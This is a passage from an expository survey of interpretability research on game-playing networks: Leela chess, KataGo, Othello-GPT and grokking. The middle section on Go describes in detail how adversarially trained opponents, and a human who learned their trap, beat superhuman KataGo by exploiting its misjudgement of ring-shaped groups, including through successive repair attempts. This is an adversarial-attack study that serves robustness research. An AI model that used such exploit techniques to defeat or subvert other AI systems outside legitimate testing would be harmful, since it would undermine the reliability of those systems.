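| Full network | 2268 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The network was getting better at chess in general over the same layers in which it lost the solution to this puzzle.

The researchers selected puzzles in nearly the same way as Jenner and colleagues, and found 8,648 in which the right first move was the network's top choice after some earlier layer but not at the end. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same conditions, so this was not a rare failure. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the 8,648. More than three quarters of the right moves give check, and a similar share are captures. In 68 per cent of cases, the network preferred a quiet move, which neither gives check nor captures a piece.

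The figure of 87.3 per cent partly reflects the selection, which favours sacrifices. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, 57 per cent of the solutions that the network found and then dropped involved a sacrifice, against 26 per cent of those it kept.

An earlier layer can also find the right move without looking ahead, because the first few layers favour captures and many solutions begin with one. In one puzzle, a rook capture that wins the queen was already the most likely move after layer 0. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the 8,648 puzzles. The results were similar to those on solved puzzles, though interfering with the network had somewhat smaller effects. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

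Another test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had found signs of look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the final layer. When the researchers cut the connection in the layer 12 head, the right move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of cases, against 9.8 per cent when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are minimum figures, because the information may also travel by other routes. Look-ahead therefore supported many of the solutions that the network later overruled, but the tests do not establish this for all 8,648.

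In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. But this comparison takes a new pass for each of those positions. In the puzzle position itself, the value output gave the player an average winning chance of only 22 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in solved puzzles. So the solution was present in the middle of the pass but had little effect on either output.

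### A habit of safe play

The researchers suspected that the last layers favour safe moves. To measure this, they used scores from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats, and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them:

preference = sum over all legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the score)

Suppose a layer gives 80 per cent to a quiet move that improves king safety by 0.10 pawns, and 20 per cent to an attack that reduces it by 0.30. The layer's preference for king safety is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.02. If the next layer gives the quiet move 95 per cent and the attack 5 per cent, the figure rises to 0.08. In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

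To test whether this shift causes the failures, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against it. They calculated which direction in the activity would most increase the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary games. Then they pushed the activity after layer 13 the opposite way. They chose the strength of the push using the general set of puzzles, where the push raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.5 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before, but failed 129 that it had solved. With the push, it also solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles with overruled solutions that were not in the general set. Pushes in random directions helped far less.

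This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it may not be the whole cause. Puzzles usually reward aggression, so making the network more aggressive should help it solve more of them, whatever caused its failures. With steering, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had got right, so there was no earlier solution to restore in those cases. The researchers checked whether their directions simply favoured captures, checks and sacrifices, and three of the four directions related to safety worked better than this would predict. The researchers did not report how the steered network plays whole games, and training only on puzzles had made Chessformer much weaker in those.

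The habit is probably useful in most positions. The final layer improves the rating by about 600 points, and one layer earlier the right move is ranked first in only 77 per cent of the puzzles that the full network solves. When the researchers ran the training search on the 8,648 puzzles, an average of 93 per cent of its visits went to the right move. Training would therefore have pushed the network towards the solutions if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. The network seems to have applied a habit that works in ordinary games to positions where the habit fails. Search usually corrects the mistake, and Leela found the right move in 98 per cent of these puzzles when it could search up to 800 positions per move.

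### Why one network nearly missed a mate in one

All these studies began with an idea of what to look for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to divide a larger Leela network, BT4, into parts without choosing the parts beforehand. For each of the two stages in every layer, they trained a substitute to reproduce that stage's output by adding up features. Each substitute had 16,384 features but could use only 30 at a time on each square. This limit makes each feature more likely to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers could then look at the squares where a feature was most active and describe what those squares had in common.

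These sparse replacement layers account for more than 60 per cent of the variation in every stage's output, but they miss much of the rest in the worst stages. Lin and colleagues therefore tested the features by adding them to the original network's activity or removing them from it.

The main example is a position in which White's queen can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn next to Black's king (Qxh7+). A white bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from taking her. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, less than the 35.8 per cent it gave to fxg7+, in which a pawn takes the knight. It gave 26.1 per cent to another queen capture. Such failures are rare, since BT4 found the right move in 99.6 per cent of 20,000 other positions with a mate in one.

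The features included several facts that a person would use to explain the mate. Three of them, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from square d3 to square h7 about the bishop. When the researchers cut these connections, the probability of checkmate fell from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent. The small drop suggests that other features carry the same information. When they pushed against the three features twice as hard as needed to remove them, the probability fell to 0.7 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because such a strong push does more than remove the information.

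Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its row. It was active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7, behind the knight. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activity to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent.

These tests show that the network uses the relevant facts, but not why it preferred another move. The best clue was White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate. When the researchers took the pawn off the board, the probability of Qxh7+ rose to 91.7 per cent. Removing only the feature that registers the pawn raised it to 90.6 per cent.

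The pawn protects White's queen on h3. Lin and colleagues suggest that without the pawn, the network treats the queen as in danger, which favours queen moves, including the one that gives checkmate. In support of this, removing the pawn's feature reduced a feature linked to queen exchanges by 37 per cent. But pushing directly against the exchange feature raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 points from removing the pawn's feature. The explanation is therefore plausible but accounts for only a small part of the effect.

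### Descriptions that fit only one way

The researchers tested some of their descriptions of features by turning them into rules that a program could check. A description's precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the description. Its recall is the share of all squares fitting the description on which the feature is active. Suppose enemy rooks cover 1,000 squares along their rows, and a feature is active on 240 squares, including 238 of those 1,000. The precision is 238 ÷ 240, or about 99 per cent, but the recall is only 238 ÷ 1,000, or about 24 per cent. The rook feature described above had almost exactly these scores.

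| Description of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| An enemy rook covers this square along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A check will cost the player a rook or queen here | 71.5% | 11.6% |

Lin and colleagues published scores for 21 features. Precision was never below 64 per cent, but recall was below half for ten of them. They attribute the low recall to descriptions that are too broad. People use one phrase for a pattern that the network divides among several features, so each feature covers only some of the cases. For instance, one feature might respond to rooks that cover squares near the king and another to rooks elsewhere.

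A description of a feature can also have high precision but be incomplete. One feature is active only on squares of the same colour as the one the player's king stands on, so that description has 100 per cent precision. But half the board is that colour, and the feature is active on only 8.6 per cent of those squares, so its activation must also depend on something the description leaves out.

Low recall matters to whether written rules could replace the network. Someone who sees that a feature is active can infer something true about the board from its description, but she can't use the descriptions to predict from a board which features will be active. She would need those predictions to work out the network's move from written rules.

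### How far the network separates into parts

Interfering with some of these parts changes the network's play as the descriptions of those parts predict. This counts against the Dreyfus brothers' view that a master's grasp of a position has no parts, at least if that view is meant to apply to networks too. Some of the parts also resemble steps, because the network has to compute information about the third move before using that information to choose the first.

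But knowing what one part does is seldom enough to predict the move. Look-ahead can find a forced mate that later layers overrule, and a pawn that plays no part in a mate can affect whether the network finds it. The parts behind different moves are also largely separate. Lin and colleagues listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two most likely moves, and on average only about 13 appeared in both lists. The network's design encourages this separation, because each move's score comes from the squares it starts and ends on. The choice of move therefore depends heavily on how the final scores compare, which can't be worked out from a description of any single feature.

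The studies also left out half of the test for separability. None of them kept only the parts it had identified and checked whether the network still played well, so we don't know how much of Leela's skill those parts account for.

Most of the evidence for look-ahead also comes from puzzles with one winning line. Tactical calculation is the part of chess that people find easiest to explain, since a player can justify a sacrifice by listing the moves that follow. Many positions have several reasonable moves and no forced line, and there a strong player relies on judging which side stands better. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that the network looks ahead in such positions, and their method would be hard to apply there because it needs a known best line to identify which squares should matter. The researchers have therefore found steps where people would also calculate, but have hardly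 tested the quiet positions where chess judgement seems hardest to break into steps.

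## Go programs that miss a rule beginners can state

Leela sometimes finds a checkmate and then discards it, but a few hundred search visits nearly always correct the mistake. The strongest Go programs have a more persistent weakness. Even when they search millions of positions before each move, they can lose a huge group of stones that a person with a few months' experience might save. Because they otherwise play far better than any human, this weakness is a good test of how general a learned skill is.

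### Stones, liberties and living groups

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to the group are its *liberties*. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

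A group is *alive* if the opponent cannot capture it. The usual way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group is *dead* if its owner cannot save it, even while its stones are on the board. When two groups without such points surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first dies, so players count each group's liberties.

None of this depends on a group's shape, so a beginner who can count liberties can count them for a line, a clump or a ring.

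### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo is a free program that learned Go by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program's network started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, rather than by imitating KataGo's. When it searched, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network on each position.

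A program that plays at random would almost never beat a strong one, so it has little to learn from. The researchers therefore began with an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to later versions as their program started to win, and then gave KataGo more and more search.

Their first program won by a trick. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass at a moment when passing ended the game with KataGo behind on points. The researchers changed KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and trained a new opponent. This took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new opponent did not need the trick, and it also beat the unchanged KataGo:

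| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The opponent is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a novice's ranking. It therefore wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

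### How the trap works

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, White began a small square group that any strong player would consider dead. Black's stones gradually formed a ring around it, and from move 74 White slowly surrounded the ring. Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a simple move. After that, Black could no longer save it and lost the game.

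KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Search gives limited help because, as in AlphaZero, most lines end with the network's own evaluation. If a line stops before the ring is captured, that evaluation contains the same mistake. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the opponent that trained against deeper search closed its traps earlier, on average about eight moves before the capture instead of six. That opponent won games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five positions from those games KataGo did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

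People can use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest then available on the server. Pelrine won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a separately trained Go program, at 100,000 visits per move. So the weakness is not unique to KataGo, and exploiting it does not require an exact sequence of moves.

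### Why a ring might be hard to judge

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested in the online discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the cause could be KataGo's convolutional network. In each layer, a point on the board receives information mainly from its immediate neighbours, so the network would have to pass a running total from stone to stone to count the liberties of a long group.

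Suppose three stones in a row have two, one and three liberties of their own. The middle stone receives a count of two from one side and three from the other, adds its own one, and gets the right total of six. This works for any group whose branches don't rejoin. But in a ring, the count comes back to where it started. If the ring has six liberties, the total is six after one circuit, twelve after two and eighteen after three, so a group in serious danger looks very safe.

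A correct procedure must keep track of which points have already been counted, which uses more of the network's capacity. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so learning the harder procedure would do little to improve the network's results in training. Small rings, such as those around a single empty point, are common, and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

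The best evidence for this account is that editing the position to cut the ring usually removes the misjudgement, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues similarly compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, which completed or broke a ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, two or three of the 256 sets of numbers in layer 26 also changed strongly across the whole board. Moving a stone had no such effect when the ring was already broken. The researchers did not remove or replace this activity to test its effect, so it could be a result of the misjudgement rather than its cause.

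Wu's account fits less well with the fact that separate code in KataGo already counts liberties and gives the counts to the network as input. Any double counting would therefore have to affect a broader estimate, perhaps of how many liberties a group will have later in a fight. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation, that convolution and a shortage of examples caused the mistakes, but he called the detailed mechanism unconfirmed.

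### Three attempts at repair

Wu tried to fix this by giving KataGo more examples. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of its training games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, began from positions that already contained rings. By May 2023 the original opponent almost never won. But when Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further against the repaired network, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

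Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two repairs of their own. First, for nine rounds, they trained the network partly against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the improved network. The network quickly learned to beat each opponent in more than 95 per cent of games and kept beating the earlier ones. But each time, further training of the opponent produced a new variation on the ring.

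For their other repair, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which, like Leela's network, can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. They trained it from scratch by self-play until, with enough search, it was about as strong as the best human players.

The table gives the share of games won by an opponent trained against each repaired network:

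| Network | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo with more added positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The opponents had different amounts of training, so these figures do not show which repair works best. But all the repaired networks still lost many games to rings, even with a lot of search. The nine rounds also seem to have made the network somewhat weaker at ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66 per cent of its games against the final network.

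The transformer's failure is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the weakness to convolution. The opponent trained against KataGo won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer (at 512 visits) without further training, although that opponent loses to human amateurs. *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* reports that the researchers had also tried convolutional networks whose layers take in a larger area, with no improvement, but those networks learned from old KataGo games rather than from games they played themselves.

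The other part of the explanation, that rings are too rare in training, still stands. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore a kind of position that neither side tends to create. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would learn to judge rings correctly.

### A missing concept or a local defect

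KataGo may never have had the concept of a living group. Someone with the concept can apply it to a group of any shape, but KataGo cannot apply it to large rings. Perhaps it has only a stock of judgements tied to familiar shapes, which would be an extreme form of the pattern recognition that psychologists found in chess masters.

However, people also misapply concepts they have. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines have arrowheads pointing in different directions at their ends, which makes the lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. We don't conclude that people lack the concept of length. Similarly, KataGo may understand living groups well in general but have a defect in one place. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes much the same choice, between a concept with one or two bugs that training could remove and errors so widespread that a new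 opponent can always find another.

The effect of cutting the ring supports the idea of a local defect. These failures depend on whether the stones link back to themselves, whereas a network that could judge only familiar shapes should fail on many kinds of unusual group. KataGo also judges a huge variety of other groups well enough to beat professionals, and they could not all have appeared in its training.

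The repairs suggest that KataGo does not have a single defect. If it did, training on some rings should have helped it with the rest. Tseng and colleagues note that the new rings differ in size, position and the shape of the stones inside, but that these differences hardly matter to a person. An amateur can defend against all of them by capturing the inner stones before the opponent captures the ring.

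They also found a failure that does not involve rings. One opponent led KataGo to give away two stones when it needed to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture. This opponent won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. After Wu added such positions to the training, the opponent won none of 200 games, so this failure may be easier to fix than the one involving rings.

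Win rates are a poor measure of how flawed a network is, because the opponents are trained to find its remaining errors. A network that judged 99 per cent of large rings correctly could still lose most of its games to an opponent that always built a ring it misjudged. No human player has faced an opponent who practised for years against a frozen copy of her. But a person who lost a ring this way would probably see why and watch for it in the next game, while the fixed copy of KataGo lost to Pelrine repeatedly.

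The comparison with illusions is also imperfect because KataGo has no independent rule for correcting even a small defect in its first impression. Someone who sees the lines as unequal can measure them, and a Go player who feels that a group is safe can count its liberties. KataGo can check its network's judgement only by search, which depends on that same judgement.

Wu's account suggests a third possibility, that the network learned a general procedure for a slightly different concept, in which the same liberty can count several times. That procedure would give the right answer for unfamiliar groups of almost any shape but fail on large rings for a single reason. If Wu is right, part of KataGo's judgement follows an incorrect rule that can be stated in one sentence.

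Two experiments would help decide between these possibilities. The first would generate a large, varied set of rings without using an opponent, train the network on some, and test it on the rest. Improvement on rings of every size and position would suggest a single defect, while improvement only on rings like those in training would suggest that the network's judgements are tied to particular shapes. The closest existing test is the nine rounds of attack and defence, which favour the second explanation, but the opponents in those rounds chose the hardest cases.

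The other experiment would use a probe to read the number of a group's liberties from the network's activity. If the network counts liberties more than once, the probe should give too high a number for large rings and the correct number as soon as the ring is cut. Researchers could then remove the excess from the network's activity. If the same small change corrected the evaluation of every ring, the defect would be local. If each ring needed a different change, the network would probably have no general procedure for judging rings. The activity that Wang and colleagues found in layer 26 would be a natural place to start.

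## Othello-GPT: how much of a trained network can be rewritten as rules

A general procedure is easier to distinguish from a collection of narrow judgements when the game is simple and the network is small. Othello, also sold as Reversi, has simple rules. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

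### A network that never sees the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights on lists of Othello moves. Each list gave only the square where each disc landed, such as C5 or D6, not which discs changed colour. The network was given no information about the rules or the shape of the board. Each of the 60 squares where a player can move was a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that B4 is next to C4.

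Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Because the moves were random, the best it could do was divide its probability equally among the legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal but not which are good. In new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy on games that did not begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's top choice was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

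Checking only whether the network's top choice is legal is a lenient test. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) adds up all the probability that the network gives to illegal moves. The total is low for most of the game but rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. So Othello-GPT follows the rules closely but not perfectly, whereas a short conventional program would never break them.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

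To work out which moves are legal, a player needs to know the current colour of every disc. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, was wrong for at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the same probe on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong for as few as 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

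*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler description of how Othello-GPT represents the board. The network predicts moves for both players, and both follow the same rules, so all that matters about a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe that labelled squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right for up to 99.6 per cent of them, while one that labelled them black, white or empty reached only 75 per cent.

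The reason is that colour depends on two facts together:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Mine (+1) | Black (+1) |
| Black (+1) | Yours (−1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Mine (+1) | White (−1) |
| White (−1) | Yours (−1) | Black (+1) |

The number for colour is the product of the other two. If the four cases are equally common, the best weighted sum of the first two columns is always zero, so it gives no information about colour. A linear probe therefore fails even when the activity contains both facts, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The representation looked complicated because the researchers were probing for the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

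Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a predictor that was given which player had placed each disc but ignored the colour changes caused by captures. It was right for 80 per cent of squares. The linear probe for black and white does worse, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The probe for "mine" and "yours" closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between a predictor of this kind and perfect accuracy.

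Steering showed that the network uses this information. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of one disc by pushing the activity along the probe's direction in every layer. They then compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted each move it wrongly included or left out as an error. Steering reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had earlier edited the activity with a more complicated method, which reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06 even on boards that no legal game can reach. Othello-GPT could not have learned the right moves for those boards by remembering similar games.

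Smaller networks do not necessarily use the board in this way. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu's *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from its activity, but editing that information did not change the network's moves to match. A four-layer network did use the information. In 2025 other researchers trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama 2, to predict Othello moves, and found similar representations of the board in all of them.

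### Neurons that act as narrow rules

A person following a list of moves would update the board after each one. Othello-GPT must work out the board some other way, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers in which to carry out successive steps.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Jennifer Lin and colleagues found that many of the network's individual units, or neurons, act as narrow rules. One neuron in layer 1 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7) follows this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

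This rule is often right because the four squares are in a line, and a disc on A4 may have captured the discs next to it. But the rule does not check who owned those discs, or whether the opponent had a disc at the other end to trap them. The opponent may have played A4 to capture discs in a different direction. In such cases, the network gets the board right only if other neurons outweigh this one.

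Jennifer Lin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", a term researchers also use for how language models do arithmetic. It means many narrow rules, each right for some inputs, whose combined output gives the answer. A human player instead applies one general rule to every square, looking in each direction for a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end.

A separate rule for each square is less wasteful than it seems, because the network has to evaluate all 60 squares in a single pass, and even a general rule would have to run many times in parallel. But the network has to learn each narrow rule separately, so it may learn one for the left side of the board without learning the equivalent for the right.

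### Turning neurons into decision trees

Singh and colleagues tested how many neurons follow such rules by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. They recorded the neurons' activity during 6,000 games and described every position with 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each square was the player's own, the opponent's or empty, where the last move was, and which discs it had captured.

To build a tree, a program finds the fact that best separates positions where the neuron is very active from those where it is not. It splits the positions by that fact, then splits each resulting group the same way, stopping after at most four successive splits, so the tree has no more than 16 end points. At each end point, the tree predicts the neuron's average activity for the positions that end up there.

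Suppose a neuron is active when C1 is a legal move because of discs on the diagonal D2, E3, F4. The tree might ask whether C1 is empty, then whether D2 is the opponent's, and so on. The researchers kept only the paths that end in high activity. They joined the answers along each path with AND, and joined the different paths with OR. The result for this neuron might be:

(C1 is empty AND D2 is the opponent's AND E3 is the player's own)

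OR (C1 is empty AND D2 is the opponent's AND E3 is the opponent's AND F4 is the player's own)

In layer 5, decision trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Weighted sums of the same facts did worse, so the neurons respond to combinations of squares, where the importance of one disc depends on the others. In many cases a short rule still describes the combination well, so dependence between factors does not by itself prevent a skill from being written as rules.

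### Putting the rules back into the network

A tree can match a neuron fairly well and still miss whatever makes it useful. To check for this, Singh and colleagues replaced the neurons that passed the threshold with their trees, in one layer after another. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its probabilities changed little. When they instead removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6, so the trees had captured most of what these neurons contribute.

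This is the closest that the game networks in these studies have come to being replaced by written rules, but the attention stages and the other neurons stayed as they were. The trees also received the true board from an ordinary program. This matters little in layers 5 and 6, where the network has mostly computed the board already, but in the early layers the program may have given the trees the answer that those layers were supposed to compute.

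Singh and colleagues also tested the individual rules. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They used the trees to find the neurons for one pattern, set the activity of those neurons to zero, and measured how often the probability of the move collapsed. If the trees are right, this should happen when the move is legal because of that pattern but not when it is legal because of the other. The clearest results were for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area:

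| The move's probability falls below | Legal by the chosen pattern | Legal by the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

On the strictest measure, the effect was about ten times as common for the chosen pattern. Over all 60 squares, it was only about four times as common (5.8 per cent against 1.5). The neurons do much of what their rules describe, but in about two thirds of cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without them, so the network must have other ways to recognise the same move.

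Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often identifies all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. They suggest that the network uses shortcuts, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game. But editing the network's internal representation of the board still changes its predictions in these positions, so the shortcuts seem to work alongside that representation rather than replace it.

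The rules did worse in a test of the early layers. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, matched neurons to rules for captures, such as "a disc on this square completes a line of two captured discs in this direction". For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and fixed all the others at their average activity. If the rules were enough, the network should still have changed the colour of the right discs. In the early layers, it did no better than with every neuron fixed. The later layers did better, but many more of their neurons were kept.

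Maar had expected the experiment to work, and called the result mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules. He had tried only one set of rules and could not rule out a bug in his code. His result is compatible with the success of the trees in layers 5 and 6, because those layers do something different. The network may work out the state of the board in a less readable way, then use readable rules to find the legal moves.

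### Whether the rest is holistic

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 failed the threshold. This doesn't show that they are holistic, because some simple rules need more than four questions. A move that captures three discs in a line depends on five squares: one empty, three the opponent's and one the player's own. The board has 960 lines that can make a move legal, and 428 of them involve at least five squares. A beginner can state the rule for any of these 428 lines, but a tree with four questions cannot fully express it.

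Deeper trees would probably describe more neurons, but the rules would eventually become too long for a person to read, as happens when researchers convert an entire network into a tree.

Single neurons may also be the wrong units to study. A group of neurons could follow a simple rule together even if each one looks irregular, which is why researchers divided Leela's activity into sparse features instead. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the directions for the state of each square share some structure. They could rebuild the directions from one set of numbers for the squares, another for the colours, and a matrix that combines the two. The network's rules for different squares might also share structure, but nobody has shown this.

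Some of the remaining computation takes a weighted average instead of applying yes-or-no rules. Maar found that the attention stages estimate a disc's colour by averaging its colour after earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and the most on a move that captured the disc. This lets the network correct an error it made about the previous position. A decision tree would describe such an average badly, though a person can explain it in two sentences. A simplified version of the procedure agreed with the real attention stages on 82 per cent of occupied squares. The computation for the other 18 per cent could be holistic, or the description could need more detail.

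### Why Othello is a favourable case

Legal moves in Othello follow exact rules, which makes rules unusually easy to find in the network. Written rules can replace the network's skill, because the rules of the game identify legal moves without errors. The experiments tested whether the network itself identifies them by using rules. The researchers knew beforehand which facts to give the trees, since only the contents of the squares and the player to move affect whether a move is legal. In chess, by contrast, nobody has a complete list of the facts that matter in a quiet position.

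Li and colleagues trained another Othello-GPT on games from human championships. To see which discs affected each network's predictions, they changed its representation of one square at a time. In the network trained on random games, nearly all the squares that affected a prediction were those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also had an effect, as one would expect if it had learned something about which moves are good.

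The championship copy was also less reliable, and its top choice was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that it can predict a move after one opening but rule it out after another that leads to the same board. It had learned from only about 112,000 games, though, compared with the other copy's 20 million, so its faults may come from too little training rather than the difficulty of strategy. A network that had learned strategy from millions of games would be a better test of whether trees can capture judgement.

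## Arithmetic: from memorised sums to a general method

Othello-GPT learned many narrow rules where a person would use one general rule. Some small networks trained on arithmetic do find a general method, often long after they have memorised the answers to their training examples. The arithmetic works like a clock, where seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 7 = 3 (mod 12), where "mod" is short for modulo, and any other whole number can replace 12.

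### A network that generalises late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of such calculations. Each number was a separate symbol, so the symbols didn't indicate that 5 comes between 4 and 6. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 and got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed almost no sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get nearly everything right.

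The researchers called this *grokking*, after the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for a deep, alien kind of understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

The delay grew quickly as the researchers showed the networks less of the table. In a task about reordering five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point made the networks take 40 to 50 per cent longer to generalise. On some tasks, the networks never learned a general method in the time allowed. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 only memorised their examples, even with 95 per cent of the table.

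### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the general method that one network learned for addition modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800, for 40,000 passes. The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around the 10,000th pass, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

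The method treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which together fix a point on a circle. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

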